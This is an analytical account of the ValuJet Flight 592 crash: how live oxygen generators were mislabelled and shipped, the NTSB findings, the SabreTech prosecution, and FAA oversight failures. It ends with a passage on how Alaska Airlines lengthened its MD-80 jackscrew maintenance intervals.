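SabreTech used coloured tags to show the condition of parts. The expired generators should have had red tags, which marked condemned parts. An inspector had to complete or sign a red tag, and staff had to keep red-tagged parts apart from serviceable ones. The mechanics mostly used green tags marked "Repairable", which they could fill in themselves, and wrote "out of date" or "expired" as the reason for removal. Using green tags bypassed both the inspector and the separate storage area.

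By the first week of May, most of the generators were in five boxes. The mechanic who said he had asked about the caps carried three of the boxes to ValuJet's section of the shipping and receiving area, left them on the floor and told nobody what was in them. According to the NTSB, most large repair shops required workers to identify anything they brought into such an area, but SabreTech had no written procedure for this. The new generators had arrived in boxes with hazard warnings, but the mechanics remembered no warnings on the boxes holding the old ones.

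On 7 or 8 May SabreTech's director of logistics told the staff to clear the floor, because a prospective customer was coming to audit the shop and an earlier customer had criticised its housekeeping. The director did not know what the boxes contained. The service agreement required SabreTech to keep removed parts until ValuJet's representative authorised their disposal in writing. The director expected someone from the airline to sort through the parts on 9 or 10 May, but on 9 May he learned that ValuJet would not decide on the visit until Monday 13 May, which was two days after the crash.

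A stock clerk offered to pack the boxes and send them to Atlanta. By his account, the director replied, "Okay, that sounds good to me." The clerk laid the generators end to end, put two or three inches of bubble wrap on top, and labelled the boxes as ValuJet company material containing "aircraft parts". He told investigators that he did not know what the objects were. He thought a green tag meant "unserviceable", assumed the canisters were empty, and did not read the reason for removal. A receiving clerk made out the shipping ticket at his request, shortening "oxygen" to "Oxy" and putting "Empty" in quotation marks. According to *The lessons of ValuJet 592* (Langewiesche, 1998), the receiving clerk later said the quotation marks were a habit.

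SabreTech paid an outside firm, Dangerous Goods Consultants, to pack and label hazardous materials, an arrangement that should have stopped the shipment at this point. The stock clerk could call the firm directly, but he first had to recognise the hazard without training, and SabreTech kept no list of the hazardous items it handled. The shop had returned three oxygen generators to another airline, VASP, in 1995 and another 15 in May 1996, without describing them as hazardous on the shipping tickets. The director of logistics nevertheless said that it had never handled oxygen generators before.

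ValuJet's ramp agents were the last people able to refuse the boxes. The airline's station manual prohibited hazardous cargo and required them to refuse anything doubtful, and both agents on duty had been trained on hazardous materials. On 11 May one of them signed for the boxes and three tyres. The lead agent showed the ticket to the first officer, who had had two hours of hazardous materials training, and asked whether he could put the load in the forward hold. The agent said they did not discuss the words "Oxy" and "Empty" on the ticket. Even if accurate, those words should have prompted questions, because a spent canister still holds toxic residue and counts as hazardous cargo, as Langewiesche pointed out.

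ValuJet's managers disagreed about the airline's policy on hazardous materials. Its president testified that the airline moved certain hazardous aircraft parts every day and was entitled to do so. Its manager of customer relations, who had developed the ramp staff's training, testified that "we do not carry hazardous materials".

The agent inside the hold laid a main tyre flat, put the nose tyre on top of it and stacked the boxes around the nose tyre. The other main tyre leaned over them. As he loaded one box, he heard a "clink" and felt objects moving inside it. The hold had nothing to tie down the load with.

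### The fire

The forward hold was a "class D" compartment, which was designed to smother a fire by limiting its air. It had no smoke detector or extinguisher because FAA rules did not require them. The generators supplied the fire with oxygen, so limiting the air did not put it out.

Flight 592 received clearance to take off at 14:03. About six minutes later, the cockpit voice recorder picked up an unidentified sound as the flight data recorder registered false drops in altitude and airspeed, consistent with a brief jump in pressure around the aircraft's sensors. A main tyre later showed damage consistent with bursting, which may explain both the sound and the false readings. Within half a minute, the pilots were losing electrical power, people in the cabin were shouting "fire", and the first officer was asking to return to Miami. The aircraft crashed at 14:13:42, less than four minutes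 after the sound.

In November 1996 the NTSB directed five tests at the FAA's fire laboratory near Atlantic City. Technicians packed generators in boxes under bubble wrap and pulled the pin on one generator. The first test, with a single box, produced only a little smoke, but the box caught fire when they repeated the test. Five boxes also smoked on the first attempt and burned on the second.

For the last test, they stacked two boxes on an aircraft tyre and put three more boxes and some luggage around it. The temperature at the ceiling reached about 2,000 °F after ten minutes. A minute and a half later it passed 3,200 °F, the limit of the instruments. The tyre burst after 16 minutes.

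The tests show that one generator could start a fire fierce enough to destroy the hold, but would not always do so. They give only a rough idea of when the fire on Flight 592 began. If a bursting tyre caused the sound on the recorder, and it took as long to burst as the one in the test, the first generator fired at about 13:54, while the aircraft was taxiing. But the test chamber was four times as large as the DC-9's hold, and its door was open for filming, so the real fire may have developed at a different speed.

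### A failure of oversight

The NTSB named three probable causes:

1. SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the live generators properly before giving them to ValuJet.
2. ValuJet failed to oversee its contract maintenance well enough to ensure that its contractors followed the rules on maintenance, training and hazardous materials.
3. The FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in class D holds.

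It also listed contributing factors. The FAA had not adequately monitored ValuJet's heavy maintenance or SabreTech, or responded adequately to earlier fires involving generators. ValuJet had not made sure that its own and its contractors' staff knew of its ban on hazardous cargo and had the right training. Neither list includes cost.

Earlier fires suggest that the danger was foreseeable. In August 1986 a mechanic mishandled a generator in the hold of an American Trans Air DC-10 parked at Chicago, starting a fire that destroyed the aircraft. The generator was attached to a seat back that the airline was carrying as company material. The FAA sent airlines a notice, which expired after a year, and did not follow up. Generators then started fires in air freight in 1992, 1993 and 1994. In 1992 a worker saw smoke while the package was being loaded into a container for Qantas, a passenger airline.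 The 1994 shipment held 37 generators, and the FAA found their lanyards taped, much as SabreTech's mechanics would later tape theirs. All four shipments lacked the proper papers and labels.

The testimony about the caps supports the Board's second cause, whichever version is true. If ValuJet's representative told the truth, the airline's own observer saw the danger a month before the crash and could not get a box moved for three weeks. If SabreTech's managers told the truth, he saw the danger but told nobody with the authority to act. In either case, more observers in the hangar would not have helped unless somebody had to respond to them. The ValuJet work card was a separate failure, which the airline could have corrected from its own offices by adding the missing step.

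### A crime

In 1999 a federal grand jury indicted SabreTech, a maintenance supervisor and two mechanics on 24 counts over the same events. The charges included conspiracy, false statements on maintenance records, causing the transport of hazardous materials and failing to train employees. SabreTech alone was also charged with placing destructive devices on an aircraft. One of the mechanics fled before the trial.

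The jury acquitted the supervisor of all charges. The judge threw out one kind of charge against the remaining mechanic for lack of evidence, and the jury acquitted him of the rest. The jury also acquitted SabreTech of conspiracy, false statements, placing destructive devices and wilfully breaking the transport rules. It convicted the company on eight counts of recklessly causing the transport of hazardous materials and one of wilfully failing to train its staff.

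The court fined SabreTech $2 million and ordered it to pay $9,060,400 to the victims' families. SabreTech was the first US aviation company convicted of crimes connected with a commercial jet crash, according to EHS Today's *Jet Repair Company Sentenced for Role in Plane Crash* (2000).

An appeals court overturned most of the verdict in October 2001 for a technical reason. A section of federal aviation law made it a crime to recklessly cause the transport of hazardous materials, but only in breach of regulations issued under that part of the law. The government had issued these regulations under a different statute, the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act, which punished only wilful violations. The eight reckless counts therefore had no legal basis, so the court also overturned the order to pay restitution. It upheld the training conviction because the jury could infer from SabreTech's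 manual on hazardous materials that the company knew its duty. In 2002 the trial judge imposed a new fine of $500,000 and three years' probation.

Florida had also charged SabreTech with 110 counts of manslaughter and 110 of third-degree murder, one of each for every person killed. The company settled by pleading no contest to a state charge of mishandling hazardous materials and giving $500,000 to promote aviation safety.

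Dubina wrote that SabreTech's personnel "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes". That statement goes further than the court's judgment, which left one criminal conviction standing. The court found the reckless counts void, so it did not consider whether the evidence proved recklessness. The jury had found that it did, and no court overturned that finding.

The signatures were false because they certified caps that nobody had fitted, but the jury acquitted the defendants and did not find that anyone had knowingly and wilfully lied. That fits the mechanics' evidence that they were thinking about the aircraft when they signed. Prosecutors charged neither ValuJet nor the FAA, so the criminal cases covered only part of the chain of responsibility.

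### An accident of complexity

Langewiesche, a pilot and journalist, thought that the search for culprits missed the point. He called the crash a "system accident", a term he took from the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some technologies will inevitably produce serious accidents because of two properties. One is "interactive complexity", which means that the parts affect each other in so many ways that small failures can combine unexpectedly. The other is "tight coupling", which means that events follow each other too quickly and rigidly for people to step in.

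Langewiesche's best evidence is the wording of the work card. Mechanics in a hurry had to distinguish generators that had "expired" from those that had not been "expended", when most of the generators they had were both expired and unexpended. To learn what to do next, they had to search a huge manual and work out that "unserviceable (unexpended)" described these generators. One tag that investigators found after the crash read "generators have been expired fired". In his view, the false signatures were part of a wider "pretend reality" in which people complied on paper with unreadable manuals and unworkable checks so that they could get on with the job, and more rules could make that worse.

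He wrote that ValuJet was showing the industry how far cost-cutting could go, but that the people involved made many small bad choices, and usually got away with them, without consciously trading safety for money. Other commentators blamed cost-cutting more directly. The Los Angeles Times' *An Air Disaster's Legacy* extended the blame from SabreTech to cost-cutting start-up airlines, outside contractors and lax FAA standards. It also described the canisters as "spent", repeating the stock clerk's mistake.

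The record only partly fits Perrow's theory. The stock clerk inferred from a green tag that the canisters were empty, a connection that no designer of a tagging system would expect. Confusion over words is less convincing as a general explanation, because several workers knew the generators were live and taped the lanyards for that reason. At least two said they knew about the caps.

Perrow's concept of tight coupling hardly applies to events before the aircraft left the gate. The generators spent about eight weeks in the hangar and the shipping area, and at almost any time someone could have fired them, capped them or written "live" on a box. Langewiesche claimed only that the case met "some" of Perrow's requirements for tight coupling. He also conceded that Flight 592 would not have burned if the supervisors had supplied the caps and checked that the mechanics used them, whatever else went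 wrong. The crash is a weak example of an inevitable accident because one cheap, specified part could have prevented it.

Brian Stimpson, an engineering professor at the University of Manitoba, made a related objection in *Operating Highly Complex and Hazardous Technological Systems Without Mistakes* (1998). He cited research by Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley on organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can halt flying if they see a danger, and is not punished for being wrong. Stimpson argued that the same kind of communication and shared responsibility in the workplace would have prevented the crash.

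If the workers' accounts are accurate, a mechanic, an inspector and the customer's representative at SabreTech all noticed missing caps or loose generators and spoke up, but the work went on. Stimpson's remedy is possible even in a hangar that relies on temporary workers, since aircraft carriers also have young crews and constant turnover. But aircraft carriers train continuously and keep experienced people watching the deck, which costs money. Stimpson suggested that smarter organisations might cost less, but offered no figures.

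In December 1996 the Department of Transportation banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft. Unlike the remedies Langewiesche warns about, which add complexity, the ban meant that a ramp agent no longer had to work out whether a canister had expired, had been expended or had a cap on, though someone still had to recognise it as an oxygen generator.

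## What the FAA inspected at ValuJet and what it missed

FAA inspectors recorded 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet between the airline's certification on 21 October 1993 and the crash, or about 11 a week. The FAA also carried out a regional and a national inspection, and in February 1996 it began a special surveillance programme. According to the NTSB, none of these three larger efforts covered SabreTech or any of ValuJet's other heavy-maintenance contractors before the crash.

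### What certification left out

A new airline needed two approvals. The Department of Transportation judged whether the company had the money and managers to run an airline, and the FAA judged whether it could operate safely. The department asked applicants for a first-year business plan, but did not ask whether they planned to contract out maintenance or training, or who would oversee the contractors. It also did not ask for enough information to judge whether the budget and staff could support a mixed fleet. FAA staff pointed out these gaps in a September 1996 review that followed the crash.

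The FAA also had little control over an airline's choice of contractors after certification. In June 1996 it announced that airlines would have to list in their operations specifications any contractor doing substantial maintenance, and that the principal inspector would have to approve each new one. Until then, it seems, ValuJet could send an aircraft to a new heavy-maintenance shop without the FAA's consent.

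### Where the inspectors looked

FAA headquarters sorted 588 inspections of ValuJet from the fiscal years 1994 and 1995 by type:

| Type of inspection | Number |
|---|---|
| Aircraft on the ramp | 226 |
| Aircraft in flight | 141 |
| Spot inspections | 46 |
| Line stations | 36 |
| Aircraft records | 31 |
| Contract maintenance facilities | 15 |
| Manuals and procedures | 6 |
| Shops and facilities | 5 |
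| Main base | 3 |
| Reliability programme | 2 |
| Structural inspection programme | 0 |
| All other types | 77 |

Ramp and in-flight inspections made up 62 per cent of the FAA's inspections of ValuJet. An inspector can use them to see an aircraft's condition, but not how a contractor has worked on it. The 15 visits to contract facilities may have included a heavy-maintenance shop, but most of ValuJet's contractors did only light checks. Inspectors had recorded ten hours of work on a reliability programme that ValuJet did not have. They had not looked at its structural inspections, although its DC-9s were old enough to need extra ones under an FAA directive.

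The FAA's Southern Region inspected ValuJet from 17 to 28 October 1994 because the airline was new and growing fast. The inspection produced nine findings on airworthiness, and ValuJet replied to all of them by mid-December.

The national inspection report, dated 31 October 1995, listed 43 airworthiness findings. Eight were breaches of federal regulations, 16 were failures to follow the airline's own procedures, and 19 were gaps in the systems meant to keep it compliant. Some were trivial, such as forms without numbers, but others were more worrying. On two aircraft, the inspectors found a switch taped so that the warning light for the main cabin door stayed off. The fuel manual gave all dipstick readings in pounds, although some aircraft used kilograms.

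This inspection covered contracted maintenance only through documents. Its one finding under "contractual arrangements" was a missing engine tag, noted in a review of C-check paperwork for N904VJ, the aircraft that later crashed as Flight 592. The missing tag had nothing to do with the crash, but the finding shows that the FAA saw heavy maintenance at ValuJet as a package of completed work cards. SabreTech's cards for the oxygen generators would also have looked complete.

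### Why the inspectors did not go to the hangar

ValuJet outgrew the FAA office in Atlanta that oversaw it. The principal maintenance inspector at the time of the crash had taken over in November 1994, about 14 months after he was first given responsibility for an airline. He also oversaw a second airline, AvAtlantic, until February 1996. He told his manager he was worried about handling ValuJet's growth. The manager asked for more inspectors of every kind, but the regional office refused because its staffing model showed that Atlanta needed no more and might even have too many. According to the manager, the model did not account for a rapidly growing airline.

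The principal operations inspector was equally short-staffed. From around August 1995, ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month, and his only assistant spent nearly all his time on flight checks. The principal inspector borrowed inspectors from other units. When asked about the pace of ValuJet's growth, he testified that he "had no right to step in and request that they be slowed", because the airline was meeting its requirements.

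ValuJet's use of contractors made the FAA's inspections harder. The Atlanta manager explained that inspectors at a traditional airline could often walk across the street to see its maintenance, training and records. ValuJet's contractors were scattered across the country, and the FAA's national work programme did not require an airline's maintenance inspector to visit the repair stations that did the airline's heavy checks.

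The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for ValuJet testified that he started an inspection at SabreTech in January 1996 but left after two or three hours to deal with a problem at another Miami contractor. The NTSB also recorded that he attended about two hours of ValuJet's own audit of SabreTech on 9 February, which may have been the same visit. No principal maintenance inspector for ValuJet completed an inspection of the shop.

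A different inspector, based in Miami, was responsible for SabreTech. He said he visited every seven to ten days, sometimes unannounced. But he also oversaw 20 other repair stations (well above the median in GAO's sample), an airline with 24 aircraft, and nine smaller operators and schools. The NTSB concluded that he could not oversee ValuJet's heavy maintenance effectively, partly because of this workload.

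Even if the FAA inspector at the repair station had found something wrong, the FAA inspector assigned to ValuJet might not have heard about it. Staff could record a fault at a repair station in the FAA's inspection database without linking it to the airline whose aircraft was there, so an inspector in Atlanta could look up ValuJet's record and miss the entries for its contractors.

The FAA also had a gap in its oversight of hazardous materials. Its security branch enforced the rules on shipping them but did not inspect maintenance shops, which it considered the job of the principal maintenance inspector. The maintenance inspectors' instructions did not require them to check how shops handled hazardous materials. The security branch had about 13 people dedicated to such materials and relied on security inspectors, who spent 3 to 4 per cent of their time on the subject. Its inspections fell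 from 7,593 in 1993 to 3,073 in 1995, which a senior official attributed to security demands and staff cuts.

Five FAA inspectors examined SabreTech from 20 to 24 May 1996, after the crash. They found removed parts on shelves without tags, a part with two contradictory tags, and containers of fluid that nobody could identify. SabreTech had no formal training programme for mechanics. The radio shop's only licensed mechanic was also its supervisor, and he worked one shift five days a week while the shop ran three shifts every day. SabreTech gave up the Miami shop's certificate in January 1997.

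The NTSB thought the FAA might have found these problems earlier if it had watched SabreTech as closely as it watched ValuJet. That is plausible, since unidentified parts were one of the reasons the generators reached the aircraft. But the five inspectors knew what had gone wrong, and GAO's comparison suggests that an inspector working alone would have recorded far less. An inspector on a routine visit could have found the generators only during the roughly eight weeks they were in the building.

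### The headquarters report of 14 February 1996

Three months before the crash, the Aircraft Maintenance Division at FAA headquarters wrote a short report on ValuJet. The division wrote it in response to two accidents (an engine failure in Atlanta in June 1995 and a hard landing in Nashville in January 1996) and an audit by the DOT Inspector General. Its staff used databases and the results of the national inspection, but did not examine ValuJet's maintenance manual themselves.

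FAA staff counted 46 violations by ValuJet since 1993, of which 20 were still open. About six concerned maintenance, and the FAA had closed all of these with letters of correction. In less than a year, ValuJet had twice broken section 121.363, the rule that makes an airline responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft. The airline had also been at a warning level on the FAA's computerised safety indicators in most of the months studied. The staff also criticised their own agency, noting "some weakness in the FAA's surveillance".

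The first recommendation was that the FAA consider immediately recertifying ValuJet, which would have required the airline to prove again that it deserved its certificate. The reasons given were that maintenance workers lacked adequate policies and procedures, that ValuJet had no data on trends in engine condition, and that its maintenance programme used reliability-based methods without a reliability programme to supply the evidence.

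The report reached neither the Atlanta office nor ValuJet before the crash. The division's manager said he personally gave a copy to the deputy director of flight standards, the part of the FAA that oversees airlines, and that another copy went to the deputy director in a package for a congressional hearing. The deputy director testified that he had known nothing about the report. The Atlanta office later confirmed that a member of the division's staff had passed the report's main concerns to the field. But the staff member did not send the report itself and apparently did not convey how strong its first recommendation was.

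At the House Subcommittee on Aviation's hearing in June 1996, Representative James Oberstar said he would have "hit the roof" if such a memo had crossed his desk. He said the memo had not reached Broderick or David Hinson, the FAA administrator.

The report might not have led anyone to SabreTech. It listed 17 of ValuJet's contract maintenance organisations but none of the three that did heavy maintenance, and its fleet count of 34 aircraft was months out of date. An inspector could have followed its recommendations for the coming year without visiting SabreTech's Miami facility. It recommended inspecting the main base twice a year and paying more attention to manuals, structural inspections, the maintenance programme, and shops and facilities.

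Recertification might have made more difference. When the FAA made ValuJet requalify after the crash, the process took about ten weeks and left the airline with far fewer aircraft and contractors. Starting it in February would probably have disrupted the work on the MD-80s, but the staff had only suggested that the FAA consider recertification.

### Halting ValuJet's growth

The Atlanta office had reached similar conclusions on its own. On 22 February 1996 the FAA began 120 days of intensive surveillance of ValuJet. The office's manager cited the airline's accidents and incidents, its reports of mechanical trouble, its rapid growth and its number of contractors.

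Early results suggested that routine inspections had missed many faults. In the first seven days, ValuJet had 132 maintenance delays, compared with about 44 a week in January. Deferred repairs averaged 58 a day, up from 12. The aircraft are unlikely to have deteriorated that quickly, so crews and mechanics were probably reporting more faults because inspectors were watching. Of six aircraft the FAA examined right after a light check, five had defects, including loose or missing hardware.

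On 29 February the FAA's three principal inspectors for ValuJet wrote to the airline's president. They listed four incidents, including two in which aircraft ran off runways and one in which an aircraft landed in Atlanta with one fuel tank empty. They said ValuJet did not appear to have a structure that could handle its growth and might have a culture at odds with the highest degree of safety.

The letter also changed ValuJet's operations specifications. These had referred to separate lists of airports and aircraft, and ValuJet kept the aircraft list in its own maintenance manual. The FAA put both lists into the specifications, so ValuJet needed an amendment to add an aircraft or a destination. This halted the airline's expansion. It also showed that the FAA could slow an airline's growth by changing a document it already controlled, although the operations inspector had believed he had no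 right to ask for that.

The NTSB approved of the freeze but thought it came too late. The freeze did not affect work already under way, and by then the three MD-80s were in SabreTech's hangar or on their way there.

The FAA overlooked heavy-maintenance contractors in the intensive programme, as it had in its earlier inspections. By 1 May it had carried out 306 inspections and made 131 findings, 46 of them on airworthiness, but had not visited a heavy-maintenance contractor. By then SabreTech's mechanics had taken the old generators out of both aircraft. The manager had given the number of contractors as a reason for the programme, but the inspectors still concentrated on the airline, and 29 of the 46 airworthiness findings came from aircraft on the ramp.

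### Why the hold had no smoke detector

The unprotected cargo hold complied with the FAA's rules, so better inspections of ValuJet would not have corrected it.

The NTSB had been questioning class D cargo holds since 1981. In August 1980, a fire that probably began in a cargo hold had killed all 301 people on a Saudi Arabian Airlines Lockheed L-1011. The Board asked the FAA either to require detection and extinguishing equipment in that type of hold or to improve the lining, and to review other large class D holds. In 1983, FAA researchers found that the agency's rules did not ensure that linings could withstand a realistic fire. A fire that burns through the lining can reach fresh air, so the hold no longer smothers it.

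The FAA responded in 1986 with tougher tests for linings and a limit on the size of class D holds. It did not require detectors, although the NTSB had argued in 1984 that no fire should burn on an aircraft without the crew's knowledge. The NTSB still accepted the rule as an adequate response to its recommendation.

In February 1988 an American Airlines DC-9-83 caught fire on its way to Nashville after a drum of chemicals leaked in a class D hold. The drum was badly packed, carried no hazard warning, and contained hydrogen peroxide, which releases oxygen, and another chemical. The cabin floor above the fire became hot and soft, but all 126 people on board escaped after landing. That October the NTSB recommended smoke or fire detectors and extinguishing systems for all class D holds.

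The FAA considered a rule for holds larger than 200 cubic feet, which would have covered the 560-cubic-foot forward hold on ValuJet's DC-9. It abandoned the idea in August 1993 because the changes would cost more than $350 million and failed the cost-benefit test that a presidential order then required. The FAA also argued that the changes would give little protection against the very severe fires caused by illegal shipments of powerful oxidisers.

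The first reason is hard to check because the NTSB's account gives the rule's cost but not the benefits the FAA weighed against it. If the rule had saved only the 110 people on Flight 592, it would have cost about $3.2 million per life. Whether that was too much depended on how many such fires the FAA expected and how it valued a life. The FAA could reasonably ask whether the cost was too high, since money spent on cargo holds is not available for other safety measures.

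The argument about oxidisers is weaker. Flight 592 carried the sort of cargo the FAA had described, and the NTSB accepted that an extinguishing system might not have put the fire out, but a detector only has to warn the pilots. The first generator may have fired while the aircraft was at the gate or taxiing, in which case an alarm could have stopped the flight from taking off. Even if the fire started at take-off, the Board thought an early warning and a system to slow the fire would probably have given the crew time to land.

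The Board therefore concluded that Flight 592 would probably not have crashed if the FAA had followed the Board's 1988 recommendation. The Los Angeles Times article *FAA Failure Cited in ValuJet Crash Report* (1997) called this the report's most stinging criticism. The FAA responded that it had already made "substantial progress" in many of the areas the Board identified.

The FAA had by then reversed its position on class D holds. In November 1996 it announced plans to require changes to about 2,800 older aircraft, and the next month the main airline trade association said its members would voluntarily fit smoke detectors. In June 1997 the FAA proposed requiring both detection and fire suppression in all class D holds within three years of a final rule, which it expected to issue by the end of 1997.

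### The grounding of ValuJet

After the crash, the FAA continued to say that ValuJet was safe. Representative Bud Shuster, who chaired the parent committee of the House subcommittee, said that Hinson had told him so as late as 11 June. On 18 June, the FAA and ValuJet signed a consent order that stopped the airline from flying until the FAA found it qualified to resume. The FAA had concluded that ValuJet had broken maintenance and flight operations regulations. ValuJet agreed to pay $2 million to cover the cost of the investigation and enforcement, which the order described as a remedial payment, not a penalty.

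Oberstar said that at least 13 of the 34 incidents cited in the order had happened before the crash, and asked whether the FAA had known about them. Shuster suspected that politics had played a part in the grounding, but the only evidence he offered was that it followed a meeting at the White House. He thought ValuJet's problems resembled those at almost every other airline, and asked why the FAA had not imposed a fine.

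The special programme's final figures suggest another explanation: the FAA knew much more about ValuJet in June than on 1 May largely because it had looked harder and in more places. By the time the programme ended on 16 June, the number of findings had risen from 131 to 584, and those on airworthiness from 46 to 412. The FAA had also begun visiting ValuJet's contractors. It found two that the airline had failed to audit, another using out-of-date check sheets, and one without the work cards it needed for inspections.

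The FAA returned ValuJet's certificate on 29 August, and flights resumed on 30 September. The airline restarted with up to nine aircraft and could add six more within days. It initially flew only one configuration of the DC-9. It had retrained its pilots and maintenance staff, hired more maintenance managers and sharply reduced the number of contractors it used.

The affair also revived a dispute over the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Federico Peña, the Secretary of Transportation, proposed removing the duty to promote. Shuster called this a "red herring", arguing that the law had made safety the agency's prime mission for 40 years. Congress still changed the duty later in 1996. The change addressed a possible conflict of interest, but the problems the Atlanta inspectors had described were too few staff and doubts about their authority. Neither the manager nor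 the operations inspector testified that he had gone easy on ValuJet to help it grow.

### The 90-day review and the new duties

On the day of the consent order, Hinson announced a 90-day review of the FAA's inspections and new rules for contracted work. An airline would have to list its contractors. Before using a new one, it would have to audit the contractor and show the principal inspector that the contractor could do the work. Inspectors responsible for repair stations would have to check that the work also followed the customer airline's maintenance programme. The bulletin that implemented these changes applied to heavy maintenance, engine work that involved opening the casing, and major repairs or alterations.

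The review, dated 16 September 1996, addressed most of the weaknesses that ValuJet had exposed. It recommended closer scrutiny of outsourcing and mixed fleets when airlines applied for certificates, a staffing model that responded faster to growth, and interim powers for regions to move inspectors when an airline expanded suddenly. It also warned that although everyone agreed the airline was legally responsible for contracted work, this "does not always translate into adequate oversight", especially when contractors hired subcontractors. The FAA separately planned to add 130 inspectors and lawyers to its hazardous materials programme.

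The new rules would have made SabreTech harder to overlook. ValuJet would have had to audit the shop before sending it a plane for a heavy check, instead of nine months afterwards, and the airline's inspector would have had a list that included SabreTech. But an audit before the work starts cannot show whether mechanics will skip a step a year later.

The bulletin also required the FAA office responsible for an airline to inspect the airline's main contractors on site. FAA officials told the NTSB that this was required only once. It was also unclear how detailed the inspection had to be. The agency later told principal maintenance inspectors to examine each airline's programme for auditing its contractors every year, but they could do this without visiting the contractors.

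The NTSB called the lack of any requirement for regular visits a "significant deficiency". In August 1997 it recommended that the FAA give contracted maintenance the same level of surveillance as work done by an airline's own staff.

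## How Alaska Airlines lengthened its lubrication and inspection intervals

The Flight 261 case concerns how often Alaska Airlines did two maintenance jobs, rather than how it supervised a contractor. The airline did the heavy checks on the aircraft in its own hangar at Oakland, California. Mechanics greased the jackscrew assembly to slow the wear on the nut's threads. Much less often, they did an end-play check, which measures how loosely the screw sits in the nut to estimate thread wear. The assembly could stay in service if the play was between 0.003 and 0.040 inch.

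Between 1985 and 1996, Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between lubrications from 700 flight hours to about 2,550, and the interval between end-play checks from 5,000 to about 9,550.

### Eleven years of changes

The NTSB reconstructed the history of these intervals from the airline's maintenance records. Where Alaska had set a limit in months, investigators converted it to flight hours based on how much the airline was flying its MD-80s at the time. These converted figures are marked "about" in the table.

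| Date | Job | Alaska's interval | Manufacturer's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Lubrication | Every second B check: 700 hours | 600–900 hours |
| March 1985 | End-play check | Every second C check: 5,000 hours | 7,000 hours or 30 months, whichever came first |
| March 1987 | Lubrication | Every B check: 500 hours | 600–900 hours |
| July 1988 | Lubrication | Every eighth A check: 1,000 hours | 600–900 hours |
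| By July 1988 | End-play check | Every second C check: 26 months (about 6,400 hours) | 7,000 hours or 30 months, whichever came first |
| February 1991 | Lubrication | Every eighth A check: 1,200 hours | 600–900 hours |
| December 1994 | Lubrication | Every eighth A check: 1,600 hours | 600–900 hours |
| April 1996 | End-play check | Every second C check: 30 months (about 9,550 hours) | 7,000 hours (MSG-2) or 7,200 (MSG-3), or 30 months, whichever came first |
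| July 1996 | Lubrication | Separate task: 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | 600–900 hours (MSG-2); 3,600 hours or 15 months, whichever came first (MSG-3) |

In October 1996 Alaska combined the jackscrew's lubrication with the elevators' but kept the eight-month limit, which still applied at the time of the crash.

The NTSB is inconsistent about the last change. In its discussion of grease, it dates the eight-month limit to April 1996 and converts it to 2,250 hours. The maintenance records date it to July, and eight months at that year's rate of flying comes to about 2,550 hours, so the lower figure is probably an error. The Board also says the end-play interval grew by "almost 200 percent" from 1985 to 1996, but its own figures work out to an increase of 91 per cent.

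The manufacturer had lengthened its recommended intervals too. When Douglas designed the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, it specified lubrication every 300 to 350 hours. The interval was 600 to 900 hours in its first maintenance planning documents for airlines and 3,600 hours in the MSG-3 documents of 1996. The manufacturer originally recommended an end-play check at every C check, or every 3,600 hours, and later at every second C check.

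Alaska therefore exceeded the recommended lubrication interval from 1988 until 1996, when a new recommendation allowed a longer interval than Alaska's. Its interval for the end-play check was within the recommended hours in the 1980s but far exceeded them by 1996.

### How the jobs moved with the checks

Alaska shortened an interval only once, in 1987, when it increased the time between B checks from 350 hours to 500. It had been greasing the jackscrew at every second B check, or every 700 hours. Keeping that schedule would have stretched the interval to 1,000 hours, so Alaska moved the job to every B check. Evidently it could adjust a job's schedule when the time between checks changed.

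In 1988, Alaska Airlines dropped the B check and moved this greasing job to every eighth A check. A checks were due every 125 hours, so the interval doubled from 500 to 1,000 hours, which exceeded the manufacturer's range for the first time. Dropping the B check did not require this increase, because greasing at every fourth A check would have kept the interval at 500 hours.

Alaska lengthened the A check to 150 hours in 1991 and to 200 in 1994. Jackscrew lubrication stayed at every eighth A check, so its interval grew without requiring a decision about the jackscrew. To keep the interval at 1,000 hours in 1994, Alaska would have had to move lubrication to every fifth check.

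Between these two increases, McDonnell Douglas reminded airlines that it recommended lubricating the jackscrew every 600 hours. In 1990 an airline had reported a DC-9 nut worn past the limit after only 5,780 hours, and the company had asked operators how often they greased the jackscrew. The 11 MD-80 operators that replied greased it every 804 hours on average. McDonnell Douglas sent out these results with its reminder in a September 1991 letter, which the NTSB confirmed Alaska's maintenance department received. Alaska's interval was then 1,200 hours, and three years later it rose to 1,600.

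In July 1996 Alaska changed the lubrication interval again, this time considering the job separately. It took lubrication out of the A check and put it on its own task card, to be done at least every eight months. Mechanics were also to grease the jackscrew at each C check.

Throughout this period, Alaska Airlines mechanics did the end-play check at every second C check, so the interval between end-play checks grew whenever the airline lengthened the interval between C checks.

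### What Alaska showed the FAA

The NTSB did not establish what data, if any, Alaska used to justify extending the lubrication interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994. Extending the C check interval in 1988 would have needed FAA approval, but the NTSB had no information about any supporting documents.

The C-check extension of April 1996 is better documented. Alaska's director of reliability and maintenance programmes testified that the airline picked five aircraft from its fleet of just over 40 and reviewed all the unscheduled defects mechanics had recorded during their C checks. Two other lubrication jobs, on some wing doors and on the elevator hinges, had a history of defects, so Alaska took them out of the C check and did them more often. It did not review the end-play check separately. The FAA approved the extension about a month after receiving the data.

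This method could identify a job that was already producing defects, but it was poorly suited to the jackscrew. Without recorded end-play measurements, a nut close to its wear limit could look the same in the files as a new one. There were also no removals to count, because Alaska did not replace a jackscrew assembly on any of its MD-80s until 1999. The NTSB concluded that a lack of maintenance history is not generally enough to justify extending the interval for a critical task, and that Alaska should have had technical data showing that the longer interval was safe.

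The principal maintenance inspector accepted the lubrication extension of July 1996 and said that Alaska had justified it with the new MSG-3 interval of 3,600 hours. It is not clear that the airline needed his consent. Its reliability programme required FAA consent for an increase this large only if the task was already at or beyond the manufacturer's interval. Alaska's interval before the extension was 1,600 hours, well beyond the manufacturer's older recommendation but less than half the new one. Whether Alaska needed consent therefore depended on which of the manufacturer's two documents applied, and both were in use.

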